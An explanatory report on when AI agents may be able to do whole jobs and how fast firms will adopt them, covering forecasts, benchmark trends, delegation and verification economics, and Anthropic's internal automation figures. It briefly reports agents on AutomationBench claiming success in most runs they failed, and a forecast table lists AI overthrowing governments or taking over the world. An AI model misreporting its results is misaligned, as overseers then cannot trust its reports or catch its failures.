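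Agents will take longer to be able to do a whole job than forecasts for its individual tasks suggest. If Ho's job required all three tasks, the chance that agents could do it by the start of 2029 would be at most 50%, because that is the chance for the article alone. If three independent requirements each had a 50% chance of being met by some date, the chance of meeting them all would be 0.5³ = 12.5%. The real figure would probably be between 12.5% and 50%, since a better model would help with all three tasks.

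The list of requirements can also grow. Ho and his colleagues prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions. If an agent became better at that, their work would shift to asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Ho expects agents to do large parts of his current work between 2027 and 2029, and to need several more years to replace him. He warns that anyone who equates a job with one of its tasks will expect the job to be automated sooner than it will be.

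Toby Ord thinks experience may be the slowest requirement for AI to meet. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he compares a newly trained superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate. It would be the best applicant for any entry-level job, but nobody would make it chief executive of Apple, because it wouldn't know the company's culture or have lived through a business cycle. He estimates that AI might take between six months and 20 years to learn a senior role, depending on the job. Many copies could shorten this by pooling what they learn, but they couldn't learn from events that haven't happened yet.

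Chip supply may become an obstacle around 2030. Wiblin says that the computing power available for AI has been tripling each year, while the number of machines that print chips grows by only about 20%. The AI industry has kept growing partly by taking chip production away from phones, games and ordinary computers. Once it uses most of the supply, that source of growth runs out. This would hardly affect a projection for 2027, but it makes a straight-line projection into the mid-2030s much less believable.

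Wiblin lists the difference between clean and messy work as one of the four main open questions in this kind of forecasting. Training on checkable tasks such as coding may or may not make AI better at work that is hard to check, and he knows of no published measurement that settles this. No test shows whether the gap in performance between the two kinds of work is widening or narrowing, because it is hard to say what "20% better" would mean for both.

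On APEX-Agents, where a program can largely grade the answers using fixed checks, the best score rose from 30% in February 2026 to 75.5% in late September. That is a gain of 0.27 in log odds per month, close to the 0.24 on freelance projects that people judge. These rates give no sign that AI agents improve more slowly on work that needs human judges, although scores on the freelance projects started much lower. The comparison is shaky because APEX-Agents changed version and the freelance index changed its set-up.

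### Sorting the forecasts by what they predict

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, forecasts what AI will be able to do separately from what it will actually be used for, though many forecasters combine the two. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. He gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than three years after AGI arrives, and a 50% chance that this will take less than ten.

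Some of his readers misread the first forecast as a prediction that office employment would collapse by the end of 2027 and offered him bets on it, and other readers corrected them. If the two estimates are independent, the chance that AI can do 90% of the jobs by 2027 and is doing half of them within three years after that is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. The total chance for 2030 is somewhat higher, because AI could also gain the ability in 2028 and be adopted faster.

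The table sorts the main forecasts by the event they describe.

| Event | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do half the freelance index acceptably | Trend, using Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 | February or November 2027 |
| Agents do three tasks from a research job | Ho, February 2026 | Even chance by late 2027, mid-2028 and about the start of 2029 |
| An AI company would sooner lose its software engineers than its AI | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Median of mid-2028 |
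| AI replaces the best AI researchers | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably in 2027 |
| AI matches the best AI researchers | Patel, November 2026 | Within a couple of years |
| AI research is fully automated | Wiblin, July 2026 | Imaginable in 2027, plausible in 2028, possibly the mid-2030s |
| AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander, 2026 | 25% by 2027 |
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander, 2026 | 50% within ten years of the row above |
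| AI surpasses every human expert | Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Over 50% before 2029 |
| AI surpasses every human expert | Erdil, November 2026 | 10–20% before 2029 |
| AI at least equals the best experts in every field | Patel, November 2026 | By 2030 |
| AI could overthrow the government | Christiano, November 2026 | One in three within a year |
| AI could take over the world, and science moves twice as fast | Ord, July 2026 | Median of 2038 |
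| Full automation | Erdil, November 2026 | Median of 2040 |

Erdil and Kokotajlo clearly disagree, since they give different odds for the same event. Other gaps are harder to interpret because the forecasts are about different events. Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 are ten years apart, but AI could equal every expert well before anyone has automated all the work that people do. Ho's dates look cautious beside Patel's, but Ho was forecasting when he could use an article written by an agent, while Patel expects AI to become very good at AI research before it can edit a video.

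Employers care about when agents will meet the human standard in a messy job, and none of these events is quite that. The freelance trend comes closest for self-contained projects. Allowing for the new set-up and for chance, a reasonable range for when agents will meet the standard on half of those projects is early 2027 to mid-2028. A job like Ho's involves more than self-contained projects, so agents should meet the standard there later, around 2029 to the mid-2030s. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 and the gains spread as Patel expects, both ranges are too late.

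### Checking the projection against Ord's list

Ord described to Wiblin 14 mistakes he often sees in forecasts of advanced AI. Some are about how people use a forecast, but most apply directly to the dates above.

He warns against treating the current benchmark as the last one. OSWorld needed a harder successor, and the Remote Labor Index probably will too, so it would be sensible to choose the next test now, before anyone knows how agents will do on it. A good candidate would include clients who answer questions and change their minds.

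Two more mistakes are assuming that inputs will keep growing at the same rate and leaving out the error bars. The freelance projection is vulnerable to both, because budgets grew fivefold between its two points and the first point is based on six successful projects. Ord also cautions against trusting work that is impressive on the surface, such as GPT-5.5's attractive bathroom picture.

Another error on the list is forecasting what AI "could" do instead of what it "will" do. Alexander avoids it by giving two estimates. Lifland and colleagues partly avoid it by stating that their date assumes no deliberate slowdown. To forecast what will happen, a reader has to multiply the probability for a given date by the chance that this assumption holds. For example, if a forecaster gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and thought there was a 20% chance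 of a slowdown that prevented it, the forecast for 2027 would be 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%.

Ord's first two entries are less neutral. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that AI research is just programming, or just "hill-climbing", which means making small changes and keeping those that raise a score. But Patel has argued openly that hill-climbing will take AI research most of the way, and calling this a mistake doesn't refute him. The list is more useful for showing that they disagree about how often progress has needed a new idea that no existing score would have rewarded.

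Ord follows his own advice about error bars by giving an 80% interval for transformative AI that runs from about three years to more than a hundred. If the remaining 20% is split evenly between earlier and later dates, he gives about a 10% chance that it arrives before mid-2029, which is close to Erdil's 10–20% for a similar event. The interval reflects his uncertainty, but it is so wide that hardly any evidence in the next few years could show it to be wrong. A firm needs a narrower forecast about something it can observe sooner.

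### What to watch for in 2027

The freelance index offers the earliest test. The line through Fable 5's score reaches about 44% at the end of December 2026 and 78% by July 2027. The line through Opus 4.8's score reaches 18% and 37% on the same dates. A result of 70% or more by July 2027, with the July 2026 set-up and budget, would favor the faster line. A result below 40% would favor the slower one and suggest that the set-up accounted for a large part of the earlier jump.

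Real businesses would give better evidence about messy work. Wiblin says that if Andon Labs' AI-run shops became profitable and competed with human managers, he would see it as a sign that AI was close to doing entire jobs. The shops were far from that in mid-2026. The café in Stockholm had $18,000 when it opened and about $2,000 two months later. The San Francisco shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so a profit would be stronger evidence than a closure.

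Ho's three tasks are worth repeating on a fixed date. If agents can reliably publish an article but still can't write one, that would fit his view that work without a clear score will take longer. If writing, chart design and research planning all improve sharply soon after models improve at coding, then the gains from training on checkable work are spreading to other work, and the later forecasts should move earlier.

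Erdil has made two testable predictions for 2027. He expects AI to be able to beat any video game in the online store Steam, and robots to be able to fold laundry and do other simple physical tasks at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects far more than that by the same date, so if these predictions come true, that wouldn't favor Erdil over him. If they fail, that would count against both forecasters, but more heavily against Kokotajlo.

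Automating AI research would better distinguish these forecasts. If a company hands its research to AI and its progress only doubles, Erdil's doubts about a fixed supply of chips will look justified. If it makes several years' progress within one year, Kokotajlo and Patel will have been right about the feedback loop. Patel's forecast also depends on agents in ordinary offices then improving as quickly, which is a separate question.

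A year without full automation of AI research would be only modest evidence against faster forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a 55% chance that AI research will be fully automated during 2027, and another gives 5%. If it happens, the result favors the first forecaster by 55 to 5, or 11 to 1, but if it doesn't, the result favors the second by only 95 to 45, or about 2 to 1. Someone who considered the two equally credible at the start of 2027 should, after a year without full automation, still give the first forecaster about a one-in-three chance of being the better guide.

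## Working out how fast a firm can change

Forecasting when firms will let agents do a job takes more than knowing when agents will be able to do it. A firm also needs to know whether handing over a task saves money, how much faster the whole process would then run, and what reorganizing would cost.

### Delegating one task

Suppose a task takes an employee four hours at $60 an hour, or $240. An agent attempts it for $25, and the employee spends half an hour ($30) checking the result. If the agent has failed, the employee does the whole task by hand. With q as the agent's chance of success, the expected cost of delegating is

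$25 + $30 + (1 − q) × $240

This is below $240 when q is above 55 ÷ 240 ≈ 23%, so an agent that fails three times in four would only just be worth using. If checking takes two hours instead of half an hour, it costs $120, and q has to be above 145 ÷ 240 ≈ 60%.

On the two trend lines for the Remote Labor Index, slow checking would postpone the date when delegation pays by roughly six to ten months, even with the same agents. The line through Claude Fable 5's score passes 23% around September 2026 and 60% around March 2027. The slower line, through Claude Opus 4.8's score, passes them around March 2027 and January 2028. Freelance projects have different costs from those in this example, so the length of the delay is more useful here than the dates.

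### When nobody notices a failure

The formula assumes that the employee catches every failure. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, drop that assumption. In their model, more effort spent on checking catches more failures, with diminishing returns. If a check catches a share c of failures, and each one it misses costs the firm L, the expected cost becomes

agent + checking + (1 − q) × [c × $240 + (1 − c) × L]

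The table applies this formula to an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. The last column generously assumes that the employee never makes a mistake.

| Loss from a missed failure | No check | Half-hour check, catches 70% | Two-hour check, catches 95% | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | **$45** | $95 | $192 | $240 |
| $1,000 | $225 | **$149** | $201 | $240 |
| $3,000 | $625 | $269 | **$221** | $240 |
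| $10,000 | $2,025 | $689 | $291 | **$240** |

The cheapest option, in bold, is different in each row. The same agent, with the same success rate, is worth using unsupervised for one task but not worth using at all for another.

The best option also changes abruptly. With these numbers, it switches at losses of about $450, $2,000 and $4,900. Similarly, Huang and colleagues prove that a tiny difference in how well two employees spot errors can lead one to delegate everything and the other nothing. Adoption inside a firm may therefore come in jumps even if agents improve smoothly.

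Often, the person who decides whether to check an AI's work isn't the one who pays for a failure. Suppose a missed failure costs the firm $3,000, but the employee feels it as a loss of only $300. To the employee, skipping the check costs $85 and a half-hour check costs $107, so they skip it. The firm's expected cost is then $625, when it could have been $221. Huang and colleagues show that this can happen when everyone behaves rationally, and that a more reliable AI can lead to worse results for some employees because they delegate too much to it.

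*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the same reasoning to whole firms. The cost of running an agent falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking its work doesn't, because checking takes human time. A firm that skips the checks keeps the savings, while its customers and others bear part of the risk. The paper notes that AI spread first in uses such as chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the result in seconds.

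Catalini and colleagues warn that a second AI model used as a checker may share the first model's blind spots. They also expect a shortage of human checkers, because people learn to judge work by doing the junior tasks that firms automate first. The shortage would take years to appear, so it matters more for a forecast about the 2030s than for one about 2027.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes selling delegation in tiers, with cheap, lightly checked agents for routine work and expensive, well-checked ones for critical work. It also proposes making some checks compulsory, for example on financial transactions and health data. This would move some firms from the first column of the table to the second or third, which would slow them down but protect whoever the missed failures would have harmed.

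### Speeding up a whole process

A process usually includes some work that agents can't do. If agents take over a share f of the time and do it s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If agents do 60% of the work ten times faster, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2 times faster. Even if the agents took no time at all, people would still need 40% of the original time to do the rest, so the process could never be more than 2.5 times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

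| Share of work agents do | Speed-up if they are ten times faster | Speed-up if they are instant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Checking the delegated work lowers these figures. If every four hours of it needs a half-hour check, the 2.2 in the first row drops to 1.9. With a two-hour check, the figure drops to 1.3.

The shares should also be measured in elapsed time rather than working hours, because elapsed time is how long customers wait. Suppose the chair invoice takes ten days to pay, including nine waiting for a signature. If agents did 60% of the remaining day's work ten times faster, the supplier would be paid about half a day sooner.

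Economists use a similar idea to forecast growth in the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that every task is essential and that doing more of one makes up poorly for doing too little of another. Even if the economy had unlimited amounts of every other task, a single scarce task would still limit its output. They call such tasks weak links.

In their model, a firm switches from a person to a machine when both cost the same, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes afterward, because machines improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people in their data. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 wouldn't have happened.

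They simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy develop like the computer industry, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last of the weak links. They describe these numbers as preliminary. They used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in the past, a measurement they call "heroic". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones again argues that the need to automate nearly all the weak links delays the large gains.

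*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, disagrees with him about how tightly growth will be constrained and also expects automation sooner. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios. The table above shows why the timing matters so much. If agents do their share of the work instantly, raising that share from 95% to 99% increases the speed-up from 20 times to 100 times, so two people who agree about almost everything agents can do may still disagree fivefold about the speed-up.

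A single firm can stop doing a task, an option the economy in this model lacks. It could, for example, pay invoices under $10,000 without a signature. This doesn't require better agents, but a manager has to accept the risk.

### When one bad step ruins the product

A slow step delays the rest, but in many jobs a bad step also spoils the good ones. Imas gives the example of a drummer who is only mostly on the beat in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer modeled such work by multiplying the quality of the steps instead of adding them. He named the theory after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

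*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them at a given quality, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Suppose a job has five tasks and the worker does each at 90% quality, so the product's quality is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. If a machine takes over three tasks, also at 90%, and the worker uses the extra time to raise the other two to 98%, the product's quality becomes 0.9³ × 0.98² ≈ 70%. That is an improvement of about a fifth, even though the machine does its tasks no better than the worker did.

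Gans and Goldfarb conclude from this that whether it pays to automate one task depends on what else the firm automates, so a firm may have to automate several tasks at once or none. They also conclude that workers' income can rise when machines do part of a job, because the tasks left to people become more valuable, and that a forecast that averages the AI exposure of each task in a job will overstate job losses. This depends on workers having something useful to do with the extra time. If they already do the remaining tasks almost perfectly, more time will improve quality little, and the firm may prefer to cut hours.

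### Handing over a chain of steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, add the order in which people do the work. In their model, a product needs a fixed sequence of steps, and a firm can give any run of neighboring steps to AI as a chain. A person checks only the result of the last step. If the AI has failed anywhere in the chain, it starts the chain again, and it repeats this until it succeeds. The computing is free, and each attempt has an independent chance of success. The expected human time for a chain is therefore

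time for one check ÷ (chance of success at every step, multiplied together)

They give an example with three steps, shown here in minutes.

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, including the check | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

A manager who considered each step separately would give the AI only step 3, and the work would take 25 + 6 + (4 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three steps in a chain, the work takes only 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 15.6 minutes. The AI needs about four attempts, but a person needs only four minutes to check each one. It is therefore better to let the AI do step 2, even though it is bad at it, than to interrupt the chain.

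Most of that gain depends on failures being random. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's two-hour tasks, so retrying those tasks doesn't help. If the firm gives the AI one attempt and has a person do all the delegated steps if it fails, the chain takes 4 + 0.74 × 39 ≈ 33 minutes on average. The cautious arrangement takes about 36, so the chain saves three minutes instead of twenty.

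The order of steps also matters in the model. In another example, a workflow alternates steps that suit AI with steps that don't. The firm does best without AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two steps that suit AI were next to each other, one check would cover both, and the work would take about 24 minutes. A consultant who counted only the steps AI could do would rate the two workflows the same.

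Better AI brings uneven gains for the same reason. In a two-step example, suppose the AI's quality is measured by its chance of success at the easier step. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts the time only from 11.7 minutes to 10.4, but raising it further to 0.99 cuts the time to 4.5 minutes, because above roughly 0.92 handing over both steps together saves time. A firm could therefore benefit little from several new models and then a lot from the next.

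Over a longer period, a firm can also change who does what. Demirer and colleagues assume that a firm pays for all the skills a job requires during every hour of the job, so a professor earns a professor's wage even while wiping the board. Suppose a job combines two one-hour tasks, each needing different skills worth $30 an hour. One person who can do both earns $60 an hour and costs $120 for the two hours. Two specialists cost $30 each, plus the time they spend passing the work between them, so splitting the job is cheaper if the hand-off takes less than two hours of their combined time. AI can make broad jobs cheaper by reducing the skills they require, but it can also favor narrow jobs by making hand-offs easier, so the model doesn't predict which will become more common.

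The researchers tested the main idea on data on the tasks people give Anthropic's Claude. People used AI on runs of neighboring steps far more often than expected by chance. They gave AI a smaller share of the steps in workflows where the steps suited to AI were scattered. One weakness is that a language model had to supply the order of the steps for most occupations, but the pattern also held in business processes whose order practitioners had recorded.

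### What reorganizing costs

If most of the gain comes from redesigning work, a firm has to pay for the redesign before it benefits. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) describes how this affects productivity statistics when a technology spreads to most of the economy, as electricity and computers did. To use such a technology well, a firm has to train staff, design new processes and build up experience, but hardly any of this counts as investment in its accounts. In the paper's example, a company assigns staff to build online ordering and teach customers to use it. Those staff produce less to sell in the meantime, so the company seems to have become less productive.

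When the new processes later pay off, the company's output seems to rise without any investment, because nobody recorded the investment it made. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, tracing a J-shaped curve. After factories got electricity, they took about a generation to redesign their layouts around it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that investors valued each dollar of a firm's computer equipment at up to $11.80, presumably because of the training and reorganization that came with it.

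They calculate how far measured productivity growth falls below the true rate:

(R − 1) × I × (growth of investment − growth of the existing stock)

R is the full value of what a firm builds for each visible dollar it invests, and I is visible investment as a share of output. Suppose each visible dollar comes with four hidden ones, so R = 5, and visible investment is 1% of output. If investment grows by 40% a year and the capital stock by 20%, statistics understate productivity growth by 4 × 1% × (40% − 20%) = 0.8 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 10% while the stock still grows by 20%, they overstate it by 0.4 points. The published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), estimates that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level after counting the hidden investment connected with computers and software.

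The J-curve is partly an accounting effect, but a firm can also lose real money during the dip. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found real disruption in factories that adopted AI, especially at older firms.

Consider an accounts department that costs $1 million a year. Giving agents to the staff without changing the process saves $50,000 a year. Redesigning the process costs $300,000 and saves nothing in the first year, then saves $400,000 a year. The table shows the running totals.

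| After | Agents added to the old process | Redesigned process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $50,000 | −$300,000 |
| 2 years | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 years | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| 4 years | $200,000 | $900,000 |

A manager judged on this year's budget would choose the first option, and one judged on four years would choose the second.

Whether the firm should wait for better agents depends on how likely the redesign is to work with today's. If it is sure to work, waiting a year loses money even if the redesign is free by then. But if it has only a 50% chance of working with today's agents and is certain to work with next year's, waiting is better. Over four years, starting now has an expected gain of $300,000, while using agents in the old process for a year and then redesigning gains $550,000. Fast progress in AI can therefore be a good reason for a firm to put off reorganizing, and slow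 adoption doesn't prove that managers doubt the technology.

The J-curve is easy to misuse as an excuse for a failing redesign. Redesigns that fail also cost money at first, so a dip in productivity isn't evidence that a rise will follow. A forecaster should look for something that improves during the dip, such as a fall in the hours people spend on each invoice.

### Agents that need a person and agents that don't

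In all these calculations, an agent takes over work somebody at the firm was already going to do. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) ask what changes if agents can also take on extra work by themselves.

People in the model have the same amount of time but different amounts of knowledge. Some are workers, who each take on a piece of work that contains one problem. A worker who can't solve the problem can ask a more knowledgeable person, called a solver, which uses some of the solver's time. Firms can also rent AI agents, which all have the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can be workers or solvers, while non-autonomous ones can only give advice. There is plenty of work, and computing is so abundant that human time is the scarce resource.

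Total output is higher when AI can work autonomously than when it can only advise. Advice is useful only to someone doing the work, so once everyone who wants an AI adviser has one, the remaining computers sit idle unless autonomous agents can use them. If the model is right, the date when AI can act alone matters to firms even if AI already gives excellent advice, because after that date a firm can grow by renting more agents without hiring a worker for each one.

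The least knowledgeable people gain most from non-autonomous AI, which gives them cheap help without adding competitors, while the most knowledgeable gain most from autonomous AI because they can direct many agents. Agents with only a worker's knowledge push some people out of routine work and into solving problems, while agents with a solver's knowledge push some people from solving problems into routine work. A government that allowed AI only to advise would therefore reduce output but favor the people with the least knowledge.

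The model also gives the number of agents one person can support:

1 / (h × share of problems the agents can't solve)

Here h is the time an expert needs to answer one request, as a fraction of the time a piece of work takes. With h = 0.5, one expert can support about 3.5 agents that solve 42.5% of their problems, or 13 agents that solve 85%.

This assumes that an agent can detect when it is stuck and asks for help. In April 2026, agents on AutomationBench reported success in most of the runs they failed. An expert managing such agents has to inspect all their work. If each inspection takes as long as answering a request, one person can manage only two agents, however capable they are. For a firm that wants to grow by adding agents, accurate reports of failure may be worth more than a higher success rate.

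The assumption of abundant computing is also doubtful for the best models. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 30 million and 170 million agents at once on frontier models (summarized in Stewart's October 2026 *Epoch Brief*). Working nonstop, those agents would supply as many hours as 140 million to 720 million full-time employees. Ide and Talamàs count over 100 million knowledge workers in the United States alone. If each of those workers directed 13 agents, the agents would have to supply the hours of 1.3 billion employees. With cheaper models, the same chips could run nearly 2 billion agents at once, which would make computing abundant.

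### Reasons to expect fast change

David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI find that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or about 13-fold a year. According to Stewart, this is four times as fast as the fall for DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as for lithium batteries. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. It also cites estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold for two sets of mathematics problems, so the price of a firm's own kind of work may not fall at the average rate.

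In June 2026, each OSWorld 2.0 task that Claude Opus 4.8 finished cost about $351, while a person's time would have cost $72. If the agent's cost fell 13-fold a year, it would drop below the person's in a little over seven months, and if it fell fivefold a year, that would take about a year. Firms often spend the savings on a newer and better model, so their bills may not fall.

Falling prices help less when checking is the main cost. After one year of price declines at Epoch's rate, the $25 agent in the first calculation would cost about $2. With a half-hour check, the success rate needed for delegation to save money would drop from 23% to 13%. With a two-hour check, it would drop only from 60% to 51%, and even if the agent cost nothing, it would have to succeed 50% of the time. Lower prices could still let a firm run several attempts at the same task, which is useful wherever a program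 can pick out the good one.

New firms can also make an industry change faster than most of its companies do, if they take customers from established firms. They have no old process to dismantle, so they can put the steps that suit agents next to each other, write down their rules from the start and hire people for the jobs that remain. McElheran and colleagues found that younger manufacturers coped better with AI than older ones did. Their surveys covered 2017 and 2021, before today's agents existed, but having less to undo is probably still an advantage.

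Agents can also help firms reorganize. An agent could interview staff about how the company treats part deliveries, draft the missing rule, convert old records and write the tests that will catch its own mistakes later. Much of the $300,000 in the accounts example would pay for work like this. If agents cut the total to $100,000, the redesign would overtake the cheap option during the second year instead of at the end of it. Agents can give this help once they can do messy work, so it would speed up the later stages of adoption more than the first.

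### Reasons to expect slow change

A person or company is still responsible for the work an agent does. If one task in a thousand leads to an unnoticed failure that costs $100,000 in compensation, the expected cost of every task rises by $100. For the agent that succeeds 80% of the time, with a half-hour check, that raises the cost from $103 to $203 and removes most of the saving. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to start selling insurance for agents' work. An insurer would need a record of past failures to set a price, and new kinds of work don't have one.

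A lack of records can also slow automation inside firms. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines taking over tasks as firms accumulate data about them. Even where machines eventually do everything, the share of tasks left to people follows a power law, so it falls more and more slowly. For example, if the share were 100% divided by the number of years, people would do 10% of tasks after ten years and still 1% after a hundred. If those remaining tasks were weak links that limited the firm's whole output, the largest gains would be held back. But the theory assumes that data is the main constraint, which would be less true if an agent could learn a job by talking to the person who does it.

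Approval takes time that agents can't easily shorten. Somebody has to grant access to the accounting system, and the firm's lawyers, auditors or regulator may want to review the arrangement. If the responsible committee meets once a quarter, the decision has to wait for the next meeting, however fast the agent works.

A firm also needs time to establish that it can trust an agent. Suppose it won't stop checking every result until it is 95% sure that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. Even if the agent makes no mistakes, the firm must check about 300 tasks, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. This would take six working days if the agent processes 50 invoices a day, but 25 years if it writes one report a month.

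High-volume work should therefore change first, even if agents are equally good at lower-volume work. Evidence about one model doesn't fully carry over to the next. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, in which time the monthly report would have provided two or three results. A firm can address this by testing a new model on old cases, if it has kept them along with the right answers.

### Estimating the delay

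A forecaster can estimate d, the delay between capable agents arriving and a firm changing. Suppose agents reach the human standard for some job in mid-2027. An established firm might need three months for a trial, six for approval and twelve to redesign the work. These durations are guesses, and a forecaster should replace them with figures from the firm's own history, such as how long it took to install its last accounting system.

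| Firm | Delay | Date of change |
|---|---|---|
| New firm that needs only the trial | 3 months | Autumn 2027 |
| Established firm that does everything at once | 12 months | Mid-2028 |
| Established firm that does one thing after another | 21 months | Spring 2029 |

With the same agents, the dates are a year and a half apart. That is longer than the nine months between the faster and slower projections for when agents will do half of the Remote Labor Index acceptably.

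Some of the work can start before the agents are good enough. A firm that finishes half of its redesign by mid-2027, then arranges approval and the trial while completing the other half, could change by the end of that year. Writing down rules, keeping old cases with their correct answers and building reliable checks are the safest things to do early, because they help human staff even if the agents arrive late.

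## Checking the forecast against what firms have done

The delays in that example were guesses. By December 2026, enough firms have handed work to AI, or tried to and gone back to their old methods, that a forecaster can check such guesses against experience. AI companies changed fastest, within months. Other software teams are following, but most of the economy has changed little so far.

### What Anthropic's figures count

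Anthropic has about as little delay as a firm can have, because its engineers know the agents well, can use new models before customers do and don't have to negotiate with a supplier. In a filing for its planned share sale, it disclosed that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Each engineer's daily code in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 average, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

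The 90% figure is the share of code written by Claude, not the amount of software produced. It could be the same whether the company produced ten times as much software as before or the same amount. The share is also close to its maximum of 100%, so even a large increase in output can raise it only slightly. If engineers still typed as much code as in 2024 and total code was 45 times as large as it was then, Claude's share would be 44 ÷ 45, or about 98%. With people typing the same amount, a rise from 90% to 98% means about 4.5 times as much code.

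The 45-fold figure measures the volume of code, and a long program isn't more useful than a short one that does the same thing. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise for the second quarter, but that figure measured code per contributor instead of per engineer and used a different baseline, 2021–2024, so the two can't be combined into a trend.

A third figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways for outsiders to track how much AI research is done by AI. Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and a person only supervises. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that no part of the work ran without people.

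IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then studied how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken over. The figure measures how much of the work Claude directs, but not what the work achieved. It may also overstate Claude's role, since a Claude model did the rating.

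### From lines of code to faster research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out how much more research the extra code could represent. If M is the factor by which code increased and β is the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding, a standard economic formula gives the increase in a researcher's total output as

U = M^β

This assumes that AI helps with nothing except code. With the eightfold rise and β = 50%, U is √8 ≈ 2.8.

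The formula also depends on an assumption about how well extra code can replace other research work, such as planning experiments. Kwa shows that this assumption hardly matters for an eightfold rise, because of a mathematical coincidence. A more general formula gives results between 2.75 and 2.86 across a wide range of assumptions. With M = 45, the same assumptions give results from 3.7 to 9.6, so the newer figure is a worse guide to productivity than the older one.

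All these results treat a line of new code as equal to a line of old code, which it probably isn't. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. People also ask agents for code they would never have written by hand. For example, Kwa's colleagues have redone a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Kwa's best guess for Anthropic in the second quarter was about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions behind it.

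AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' output does, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which multiplying researchers' output by some factor multiplies the speed of progress by that factor to the power 0.55. By this rule, 2.8 times the output would make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

This can be compared with METR's direct estimate, which implied that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, as Lorica explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Working backward through Greenblatt's rule gives

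U = 1.74^(1 / 0.55) ≈ 2.7

A 45-fold increase in code may have accompanied a 2.7-fold increase in what researchers got done. The lowest result for M = 45 was 3.7, which is still higher than 2.7 and suggests that much of the new code is worth less than the old.

The direct estimate is imprecise too. It is based on a speed-up from all causes that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

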